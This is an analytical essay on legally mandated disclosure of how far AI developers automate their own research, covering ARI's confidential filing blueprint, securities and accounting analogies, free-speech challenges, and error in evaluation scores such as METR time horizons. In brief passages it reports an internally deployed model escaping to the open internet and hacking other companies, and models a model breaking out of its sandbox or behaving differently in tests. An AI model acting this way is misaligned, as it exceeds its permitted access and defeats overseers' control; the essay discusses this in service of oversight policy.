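Security is one reason to want this information. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence the development of later systems.

If automation changed materially between quarterly reports, the developer would have to file again within four business days of discovering the change. This filing would give auditable measures of the change and list any steps the developer's own safety framework had required in response.

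The filings would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Companies would publish summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive than the other categories and more useful to the public. The government would publish an annual report combining the companies' data. If the regulator had questions about a filing, it could examine the company's records or send in an accredited private verifier.

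Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records. The blueprint protects a developer that finds and corrects its own errors in good faith. If a company reported a share of 15%, then found that its software had mislabelled some jobs, it could file the correct figure of 22% without penalty. The government also could not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, which works as a limited safe harbour. But the regulator could still respond to a truthful filing with stricter reporting duties, or use the findings to judge whether the developer had followed its framework. Each framework must include conditions for stopping development, so a developer that honestly reported meeting one of them might have to stop work.

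*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on ARI's push to give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the kind of reporting that ARI used in its blueprint.

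### The securities-law model

In a statement quoted in Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, compares AI companies to carmakers, banks and drug companies, which already follow clear federal rules. The filings are modeled on those required of publicly traded companies. These companies file a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of the year, with financial statements and management's account of the results. They also file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days, after certain important events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor. Since 2023 these events have included material cybersecurity incidents.

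"Material" has a fairly settled meaning in securities law. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. ARI's filings would go to officials rather than investors, and the blueprint does not define a material change in automation. The sudden arrival of a model that designs its own experiments would surely qualify. But if the automated share rose by one percentage point a week, it might never prompt a special filing, although the next quarterly report would show the 13-point increase.

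Companies already make claims about AI in their securities filings. Pinedo, Breyer and Edrington (2026), lawyers at Mayer Brown, explain that the SEC has no disclosure rules specific to AI but increasingly evaluates such claims under its general rules against misleading statements. The SEC's main concern is "AI washing", in which companies overstate what their AI can do or make unsupported claims about automation. ARI's regulator would also have to worry about understatement. A developer with public shareholders might be tempted to tell investors that AI does most of its research and to tell the government that people do. A regulator could compare the two accounts, and a developer that had to reconcile them would find it harder to overstate AI's role to investors or understate it to the government.

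*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an item for AI incidents to the SEC's Form 8-K and a section on AI to the annual report, Form 10-K. The duty to report would depend on materiality rather than abstract capabilities. An existing regulator could enforce these rules with existing penalties. However, they would miss developers that have no reporting duties under securities law, and might miss events that endanger the public but matter little to investors. ARI avoids both problems because it covers companies based on their computing power and spending, and its subject is the automation of research.

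The biggest difference between ARI's scheme and its model is secrecy. Anyone can read a 10-Q, so analysts, journalists, competitors and shareholders' lawyers all look for mistakes in it. Under ARI's scheme, only officials and their contractors could check the full filings. The secrecy may be unavoidable, because the filings would contain information that competitors want, but it makes the regulator's expertise much more important.

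### How accountants treat estimates

Financial reporting requires companies to include some estimates that an outsider can't check exactly. A manufacturer that sells 100,000 devices under warranty has to estimate the cost of repairs that haven't happened yet. If it expects 4% of the devices to fail and each repair costs $200, it records $800,000. If the failure rate could be anywhere from 3% to 6%, the true cost could be $600,000 to $1.2 million. Leaving the estimate out would be worse, because that would amount to reporting a repair cost of zero.

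The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting standards used in most of the world outside the United States. Its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) says that useful information must be relevant, meaning that it can affect readers' decisions, and must faithfully represent what it claims to represent. Older versions called the second quality "reliability", and accountants still speak of a trade-off between relevance and reliability. The IASB says that an estimate can still be useful even when measurement uncertainty is high, provided the company describes the estimate clearly and explains its limits.

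The IASB allows for three outcomes when the most relevant figure is also very uncertain. The uncertain estimate may still be the most useful information if it comes with an explanation. If it is too uncertain to be a faithful representation, a slightly less relevant but more certain estimate may be better. In limited circumstances, no estimate is useful and the company should provide information that does not depend on one. These outcomes closely resemble the three positions on AI metrics, but the IASB applies them to different cases rather than treating them as rival policies. ARI's preference for auditable measures fits the second outcome, which assumes that the substitute is only *slightly* less relevant.

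The SEC's rules on critical accounting estimates are one example of how companies can be required to explain uncertainty. An estimate is critical if it involves significant uncertainty and has had, or is reasonably likely to have, a material effect on the company's finances. The company must explain why the estimate is uncertain. If the information is material and reasonably available, the company must also say how much the estimate or its assumptions have changed over time, and how sensitive the reported amount is to the methods and assumptions used.

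A developer could explain a self-estimate in the same way. Suppose its agents completed 40,000 research tasks in a quarter, and it assumes a researcher would have needed three hours for each. It reports 120,000 researcher-equivalent hours. The total would be 80,000 at two hours a task and 200,000 at five. If the developer had assumed four hours in the previous quarter, it would report the change, because otherwise a reader might mistake the new assumption for a fall in AI's contribution.

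This also makes part of the self-estimate auditable, so the line between auditable measures and self-estimates is not sharp. An examiner can count the tasks and repeat the multiplication, leaving only the three-hour assumption open to dispute. The IASB calls this indirect verification, which means checking the inputs to a calculation and redoing it with the same method. ARI's blueprint does not ask developers to explain their self-estimates this way, but a regulator could require it in the measurement rules.

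The manufacturer eventually finds out how many devices failed, so its auditor can compare past warranty estimates with the actual repair bills and challenge a company that is always too optimistic. AI researchers mostly lack this check, because nobody will ever observe how long the 40,000 tasks would have taken without AI, or how quickly the research would have gone. A company could give a sample of the tasks to researchers without AI, but unless it does, its self-estimates could be wrong in the same direction for years. This is a good reason to give those self-estimates less weight than accountants give to a warranty estimate.

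### An exact share and an unknown speed-up

Suppose a developer's total research computing stays the same for a year while the share that agents use without human direction doubles from 15% to 30%. Examiners confirm both figures from the logs. An official wants to know how much faster the research is going.

In a very simple model, research output depends on the share of autonomous computing, *s*, and on how productive that computing is:

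output = computing power × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *q*]

Here *q* is the amount of useful research that an hour of autonomous computing produces, compared with an hour of computing directed by people. If *q* is 0.5, agents waste a good deal of it on poor experiments. If *q* is 5, they have become much better than people at choosing and running experiments. With *q* constant over the year, the same doubling of the share has very different effects:

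| Productivity of autonomous computing (*q*) | Change in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −8% |
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | +13% |
| 5 | +38% |
| 10 | +57% |

A more careful audit of the share would not narrow this range, because all the uncertainty is in *q*. The share is exact, but the official cannot tell from it whether research has sped up at all. This is a problem for ARI, which wants the filings partly to learn whether automation leads to runaway acceleration. The computing share may be much less relevant to that question, not just slightly less.

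In this model, the share does limit the change in output to between an 18% fall and a doubling, whatever the value of the constant *q*. But those limits assume that *q* stayed the same during the year. If better models had raised it from 1 to 5, output would have risen by 120%. The model also ignores the time that agents free up for researchers to do other work, and the share does not show how much total computing grew. A developer whose share doubled while its total research computing tripled would be giving agents six times as much computing power as before. A regulator would therefore need the totals as well as the shares.

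Auditable measures can be much more relevant to questions about oversight. If an official wants to know whether people still review most of what the agents produce, the share of outputs reviewed is close to a direct answer.

### What outsiders could do with the inputs

Defenders of auditable measures can reply that companies don't need to estimate how much AI speeds up their research, because outsiders could work on that question using exact inputs. Suppose one analyst thinks *q* is 1 and another thinks it is 3. From the same filings, the first would conclude that research output rose by 0% and the second that it rose by 23%. They can see that they disagree only about *q*, and they can look for evidence on it. If the company reported only that AI had made its research 20% faster, neither analyst could tell which assumption had produced the figure. Analysts could also apply the same assumptions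 to every developer, whereas each company's own estimate may rest on different ones.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly argues that companies should share information publicly, so that outside experts can "model, project, and publish on associated trends and impacts". It presents this as a return to an older norm. In 2020 OpenAI published details of how it designed and trained GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed results on how computing power, data and model design affect performance. Researchers elsewhere could use these details in their own work.

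This reply works less well for confidential filings. University researchers would get a combined annual report and a few public summaries, too little to estimate *q* for any one company. Government staff and perhaps accredited verifiers would build and compare the estimates instead. To get some of the benefits of open debate, the regulator could give the same filings to two or three independent teams under confidentiality rules and publish the range of their conclusions.

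*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani for the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic let METR examine internal data over about 11 weeks and interview employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself was much of the reason. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR's researchers disagreed on some points, and Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail they could publish. The review supports the defenders' reply, because it suggests that outsiders with good access can form their own estimate from a company's data and report their doubts about it. But METR had interviews and a wide range of internal data, far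 more than a quarterly table of computing shares would provide.

### What an audit leaves to judgement

An auditor can check a figure only against a definition, and "autonomous work" has no obvious one. Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes writing instructions, and an agent then runs 200 experiments over the weekend. It is unclear whether that work counts as autonomous, because a person chose the question. According to Sarma and colleagues, no disclosed system yet sets its own research agenda, so under a strict enough definition every developer could report that none of its work was autonomous.

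A rule might instead count any job that runs longer than a set time without human input. Suppose 60% of a developer's research computing goes to jobs that run for more than ten minutes without human input, 35% to jobs that run for more than an hour, and 15% to jobs that run for more than eight hours. An auditor could confirm all three figures from the developer's logs, yet the largest is four times the smallest. If the regulator chose a one-hour limit, a company could have an employee approve each job every 50 minutes and report a share close to zero. Asking for the whole distribution would avoid this problem and let readers choose their own cut-off, but it would not show whether the employee had thought about the approval.

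The share of outputs that people review has similar problems. An output could be a line of code, a completed task or a finished experiment. If staff read 40 of 100 code submissions, and those 40 contain 800 of the 1,000 individual changes, the share reviewed is 40% counted by submission and 80% counted by change. The share is also a poor guide to how much the reviewers learned. A random 1% of a million outputs is 10,000, enough to estimate fairly precisely how often the agents make obvious mistakes. Half of 20 outputs is ten, from which the company can learn very little. A high share matters more when the aim is to catch each bad output before anyone uses it.

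ARI's test of meaningful oversight would deal with some of this, but applying it also takes judgement. If ten reviewers work eight hours a day and agents produce 2,000 outputs in that time, the reviewers have 2.4 minutes on average for each output. An examiner could confirm that figure from the logs but would still have to decide whether a person can properly assess an experiment in that time.

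## The case for keeping capability metrics out of legal mandates

Some people who want developers to be more open about automated AI research would still leave capability metrics, even those an examiner can check, out of the law. They would require companies to disclose how they manage risk and what has gone wrong, but let companies decide which numbers to publish. People with different aims, including some who want more measurement, have made several separate arguments for this policy.

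### What the Institute for Progress would require

The Institute for Progress takes this position in a report from August. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, sort the information they want from companies into five categories:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how much each training method contributes to progress
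- how well AI performs research tasks, such as coding, running experiments and managing projects
- how far each company has automated its own research
- risk management practices and incidents
- model behaviour specifications, which describe the values and norms a company trains its models to follow

They urge companies to publish information in all five categories, but they want Congress only to require disclosure of risk management, incidents and behaviour specifications, and to protect whistleblowers. For trends in capability and automation, they write, "we do not recommend legal mandates".

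Fist and colleagues give no reason for that recommendation. The closest they come is a set of five criteria for all 23 of their recommendations. Policies should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be cheap or useful even if the risks prove unlikely. They should also avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Fist and colleagues do not say which of these criteria a duty to report metrics would fail. Secrecy does not seem to be the reason, because they call the commercial and geopolitical concerns manageable and think the public interest in each company's automation outweighs them.

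People who want to keep capability metrics out of legal mandates would get them by other means. Employees of AI companies would press their leaders to publish, and industry bodies would help restore older norms of openness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would get at least $84 million a year and place staff inside the companies. Officials could then learn about capabilities first-hand, as long as the companies gave them access.

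Incident reports would still bring some measurement into the law. Fist and colleagues think the AI Incident Reporting Act would work well for internal models. The bill would require a report when such a model, unprompted, "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. A company can't know whether its model has done this without measuring something, and the bill's wording doesn't specify what to measure.

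### Methods that do not yet exist

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Companies would evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. They would also share measurements of that progress with CAISI. Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan's (2026) mark-up of the blueprint, which objects that many of the methods needed do not exist. There are no agreed methods for measuring self-improvement or loss of control, or even for testing cyber and weapons capabilities. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop them later with the companies.

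Khan argues that a duty to monitor something does not bind anyone if the field cannot define it. If a law required companies to report their "progress towards recursive self-improvement", one company could report the share of its code that AI writes, and another could report how quickly its models improve. Both would have complied, but an official could not tell from their reports which was further along.

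This argument concerns the order of work and doesn't support leaving metrics out permanently. Khan mainly fears that Congress will override state laws before the federal methods are ready, leaving no working rules in the meantime. Khan considers transparency reports the part of the blueprint that Congress could set up fastest, because SB 53 and the EU Code already provide templates. The law would still have to specify the fields, the schedule, where to file and who settles disputes over redactions. The argument is therefore strong against requiring a measure of self-improvement today, but much weaker against requiring companies to report the results of tests they already run.

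Incident reports have a similar problem. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, but Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. "Critical safety incident" could cause the same kind of dispute. Developers also can't observe incidents involving models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. A regulator can avoid some of the difficulty by defining incidents by their consequences, such as unauthorised access to another company's computers. Such consequences are easier to define than progress towards self-improvement, but this definition excludes the near misses that would give an early warning.

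### Measures that go out of date

A metric written into a statute may stay there long after it stops being useful. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. Anthropic has an interest in flexible rules, but outdated metrics in law are a real problem.

Fist and colleagues cite a trend in which the time horizon for software tasks doubles roughly every seven months. Suppose a law requires companies to report results on a set of tasks, the longest of which takes a skilled person 16 hours, and the best model's time horizon is two hours. The horizon would reach 16 hours after three doublings, or 21 months. After that, the test would have no tasks long enough to measure further progress. If replacing the test took four years, the horizon would meanwhile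 grow by a factor of about 116 (2^(48/7)). Reported scores would level off near the maximum, and readers could wrongly conclude that the technology had reached its limit.

Congress could avoid this by naming the quantity it wants measured and letting an agency choose the test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly advises that lawmakers should be able to replace the metric used in a threshold that triggers legal duties, as well as change its value. But Khan explains that to change a binding rule, federal law requires an agency to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for the change. This procedure protects the public from rules written quietly to suit the industry and lets companies plan ahead, but it may be too slow for a test that stays useful for less than two years.

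Another solution is to require developers to report the tests they relied on when deciding to release a model, along with the harness, the number of trials and the known errors. Such a law wouldn't specify any tests, so it would stay current as companies change theirs. But companies may rely on different tests, which would make their results hard to compare.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, a proposal for federal law, would require developers to test their models against four categories of risk and publish a summary of the results. They would also have to publish a system card with each major release and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic has warned against fixed standards, but because it accepts a duty to report results, its warning is better evidence against writing a particular test into law than against requiring developers to disclose their results.

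### Official numbers and false authority

A legal mandate can also make a weak metric look more trustworthy than it is. Khan raises this concern about OpenAI's plan for CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it would assess. If a respected public body used standards shaped by industry, it would lend the government's credibility to the industry's preferences, which Khan considers worse than a more modest, less respected body.

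Suppose a regulator adopts a developer's biology test and treats any score above 60% as a cause for concern. A model scores 55%, and the company tells customers that the model passed the government's test. If the test covers textbook knowledge, but the real danger is that a model could help someone fix a failed laboratory procedure, the score is a poor measure of that danger. The 55% would have attracted little notice as one line in a system card, but the official threshold makes it look like a safety certificate. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people treat it as a target, could make the problem worse.

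As a remedy, Khan proposes that the public body publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over their content. Confidential filing would also help, because a company could not easily advertise a score that only the regulator had seen. Officials could still trust the score too much, so the filing would also have to explain what the test leaves out.

A mandate gives a poor number too much authority, but leaving the number out can also mislead people. If an official report describes a company's safeguards at length and never mentions what the model can do, readers may assume that its capabilities are nothing to worry about. Or they may rely on the figures the company chose to publish, since no others are available, which may give the company's marketing too much influence.

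### Compelled speech

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, so the company can challenge the law under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three standards that courts apply:

| Standard | When courts use it | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
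| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | For commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | It is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

A chart from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) lists an even easier test for disclosures about conduct that the government regulates. Such disclosures need only a rational connection to a legitimate interest unrelated to speech.

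Courts disagree about how settled a fact must be to count as uncontroversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's rule that shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the notice said only that exposure might exceed federal guidelines. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disputed the risk. By this reasoning, "the model scored 43% on this test with this harness" should be fairly easy to defend, since it is true even if the test is poor, while "the model poses a high risk of helping to build a biological weapon" would be much harder.

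The most useful recent guide is a court ruling on greenhouse gas disclosure. The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups challenged two state climate laws, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. On 9 November 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that California could require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court treated these reports as factual commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*. It found that California probably could not require figures for emissions by suppliers and customers. The state also probably could not require reports on climate-related financial risk, because those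 called for predictive and subjective judgements. One of the three judges would have blocked the reporting of operational and energy emissions too, and the decision could face further review.

If courts treat AI the same way, the share of a developer's computing power that agents use would resemble a company's own emissions. A test score is also a fact about the company's own product. An estimated probability of catastrophe would look more like the climate risk report. A staff survey falls in between, because the average answer is a fact but the claim that AI has doubled the company's output is a judgement.

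This is a problem for people who would mandate practices instead of numbers. The Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state can require companies to publish their existing policies, so a duty to publish a safety framework may be fairly secure. But a duty to explain how the company judges catastrophic risk could be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a duty to report a test score. The same court blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children, partly because businesses had to "opine on" those risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts rather than judgements and to connect disclosures to the product, which favours some metrics over some descriptions of risk management.

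The main AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block it. The free-speech group FIRE makes similar First Amendment arguments in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, as does the venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial interest in AI, in *AI and the First Amendment*. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He applied *Central Hudson* but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). AB 2013 lets developers give dataset sizes as ranges and estimates, and the judge did not object to this. Imprecision alone therefore doesn't seem to put a disclosure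 at legal risk.

The Institute for Law & AI, where Sokhansanj and Arnold work, warns that xAI's arguments would call into question SB 53, the RAISE Act, and common financial and safety disclosures. ARI joined a brief against xAI, and its spokesperson said in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that the company's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November.

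Confidential filing largely answers the objection that the state is making a company speak against itself in public, but it could also weaken one defence of the law. The judge in the xAI case treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and a confidential report doesn't help customers. The government would have to rely on another justification, such as its need for information about conduct it regulates.

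### Whether officials could write good standards

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, doubts that policymakers can design good technical standards yet. In his February 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he opposed government standards for safety, security and testing for the time being, and thought that trying to write them would probably make companies' practices worse. He also expected more advanced AI to change which standards are possible and desirable. On this view, SB 53's choice to leave the details to developers is partly a strength.

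But Ball did not want the public to take companies at their word. He compared the current situation to a law that required Walmart to publish its income but provided no auditors to check it. He proposed private auditing under public oversight, as in finance. He roughly estimated that financial audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue.

The comparison with financial auditing supports more standardisation than Ball wanted. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed measurement rules. Ball notes that a private non-profit writes these rules under SEC supervision. Without equivalent rules, an AI auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it described, but would have no agreed basis for judging whether the tests were adequate. A private standards body might meet Ball's objection to rules written by officials. Officials also would not have to design any tests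 under a law that only made companies report their own results.

### What a regulator would know about one model

Ball's essay discusses GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI released after SB 53's transparency rules took effect. A regulator that knew only about the company's practices and any incidents could read OpenAI's safety policy, which the company had published voluntarily for more than two years. It might also learn that staff used the model to monitor and debug its own training run and that early versions helped to improve later ones. OpenAI said many of its researchers and engineers considered their jobs fundamentally different from what they had been two months earlier.

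None of this would tell the regulator whether the model did 5% or 50% of the work, or whether the research went any faster. Several other questions would also be hard to answer:

| Question | What practices and incidents would show | What a metric could add |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model more capable than the last one? | The company's description | Scores for both models on the same test |
| Did the company's policy require extra safeguards? | The company's conclusion | The test result beside the company's own threshold |
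| Do the safeguards work? | Whether anyone has noticed a failure | The share of staged attacks that they stop |
| How much research does the model do? | That staff use it, and for what | Its share of research computing or completed tasks |

Capability test results matter even to someone who cares only about a company's practices. If a policy says that a company will add safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability, an inspector needs the test result to check whether the company followed it. Without the result, the inspector can check only that the company reached a conclusion. According to Ball, people argued online about how to interpret OpenAI's policy after the release because no institution existed to settle the question.

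An empty incident record, like a short run of clean test trials, is weak evidence of safety, particularly for a new model. A model with a 10% chance of breaking out of its restricted environment at each opportunity still has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of a clean record after 20 opportunities. A thousand staged trials would almost certainly reveal the problem, if the model behaved in them as it does in real use.

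Regulators also learn of incidents only if the law requires companies to report them. Fist and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent case in which an internally deployed model got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. The reporting duties they recommend would help close this gap, but regulators would still receive the report only after the break-in.

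A law could leave publication voluntary but require developers to keep the test results behind each release decision and show them to regulators on request. The government would not have to choose a metric or publish a score, and regulators could still ask why a company had decided that its model was below the threshold.

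## How large the errors in test results are, and how they are reported

A regulator who asks for the test results behind a release decision needs to know how wrong those results could be. Random error is easier to measure, because testers can compute it from the results. Other errors are often larger, and testers can find them only by knowing how the test might have gone wrong.

### Sampling error

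A score of 60% on 200 independent software faults has a standard error, or typical random error, of about 3.5 percentage points. For a sample this large, the 95% confidence interval is

score ± 1.96 × standard error

which is 60% plus or minus about 7 points, or 53% to 67%.

Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, noted in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that developers usually print the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool, so the confidence interval around a score estimates how well the model would do on the whole pool.

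The simple formula gives too narrow an interval when the questions come in groups. Suppose the 200 faults are five from each of 40 programs. A model that understands a program will tend to repair all five of its faults, and a model that doesn't will tend to miss them all, so the test contains less information than 200 unrelated faults would. If each group has *m* questions, and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

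clustered standard error = standard error × √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of √3, to 6 percentage points, and the interval becomes 48% to 72%. If the correlation were perfect, the 200 faults would give only as much precision as 40 independent ones.

Social scientists developed clustered standard errors, and Miller's paper applied them to AI tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only about a tenth. Readers can't guess the size of the correction, so a developer should report the number of groups as well as the number of questions. Meta's report on its Llama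 3 models was one of the few to include confidence intervals, and Miller thought the intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow.

Models often give different answers to the same question, so asking each question several times also reduces random error. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each one twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repetition can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A tester who asks 200 questions ten times each and treats them as 2,000 separate questions will report a confidence interval that is much too narrow.

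Comparing two models requires another calculation. Suppose a second model repairs 67% of the same 200 faults, and ignore the grouping for simplicity. If an analyst treats the scores as unrelated, the difference is 7 points plus or minus 9, so it could easily be luck. But the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the margin falls to 6.7 points, just small enough to rule out a tie. To calculate this margin, the analyst needs the question-by-question scores, or at least their correlation, because two separately published intervals don't provide enough information.

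These calculations don't require advanced statistics. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library for them and says that "every routine it implements is decades old". It also warns that scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### Ten attempts at a network attack

Some tests are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. In one test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, a model tries to carry out a cyberattack on a simulated network. The results include 3 successes in 10 attempts and 6 in 10.

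For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 2% to 58%, but it relies on an approximation that works badly for so few attempts. An exact method, which includes the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result, gives about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would happen only about one time in forty, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare. For 6 successes in 10, the exact interval is about 26% to 88%.

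If a model's true success rate were 45% in two tests of ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. An official who saw the rate rise from 30% to 60% might therefore be wrong to conclude that the danger had doubled. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 10 points takes almost 100 attempts. More attempts at the same simulated network wouldn't show how the model would do against a network with different defences.

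Three successes in ten attempts are enough to establish that a model can complete the attack, and that may be all an official needs to know before asking for stronger safeguards. The result is much less useful for judging whether the next model is more dangerous.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more complicated error because METR has to infer it from many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

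chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, roughly the fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. METR could not check the last prediction because the suite had no tasks over 30 hours long.

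METR finds the interval by bootstrapping. It draws a random set of task families (groups of similar tasks), then random tasks within them, then random attempts at those tasks, any of which can be drawn more than once. It then refits the curve, and repeats this process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting time horizons form the interval. Sampling by family accounts for the similarity between tasks in the same family, much as clustered standard errors do.

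| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The first four rows come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models in the January release of the current task suite. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR and warns against taking the 12 hours literally.

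The interval widens at the top because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find its limit. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where its ability ends. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Lee quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

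The interval leaves out errors in the human times. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of the estimated times within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be there partly because someone overestimated their length, so this error tends to raise the time horizons of the best models. Correcting for it might lower these horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

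### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. Its software had penalised steep slopes, using a common technique called regularisation that limits how much a few data points can affect a fitted curve. This made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model's curve crosses 50% near the longest tasks, where there is little data to constrain it, and a shallower curve crosses at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

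Bootstrapping could not have revealed the mistake because METR used the same penalty each time it fitted the curve, so the whole interval moved with the estimate. The corrected values stayed within the old intervals only because those intervals were so wide.

The fitted curve can give odd results even when no one has made a mistake. When METR altered the results for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real results, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, which moved the point where it crossed 50% towards longer tasks. Other reasonable curves gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published lowered the estimate to about 7 hours, although METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

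The choice of tasks affects results more than any of this. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%. The estimated doubling time for the best models' horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

In another January note, a METR researcher argued that the long-run trend is much more reliable than the figure for any one model (METR (2026)). Time horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two in one model hardly changes the slope. This argument is convincing for the whole period since 2019, but weaker for the last year or two, which matter most to a regulator looking for an acceleration. Much of the recent trend depends on a few tasks. According to the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot*, only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours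 decided the results for 2025.

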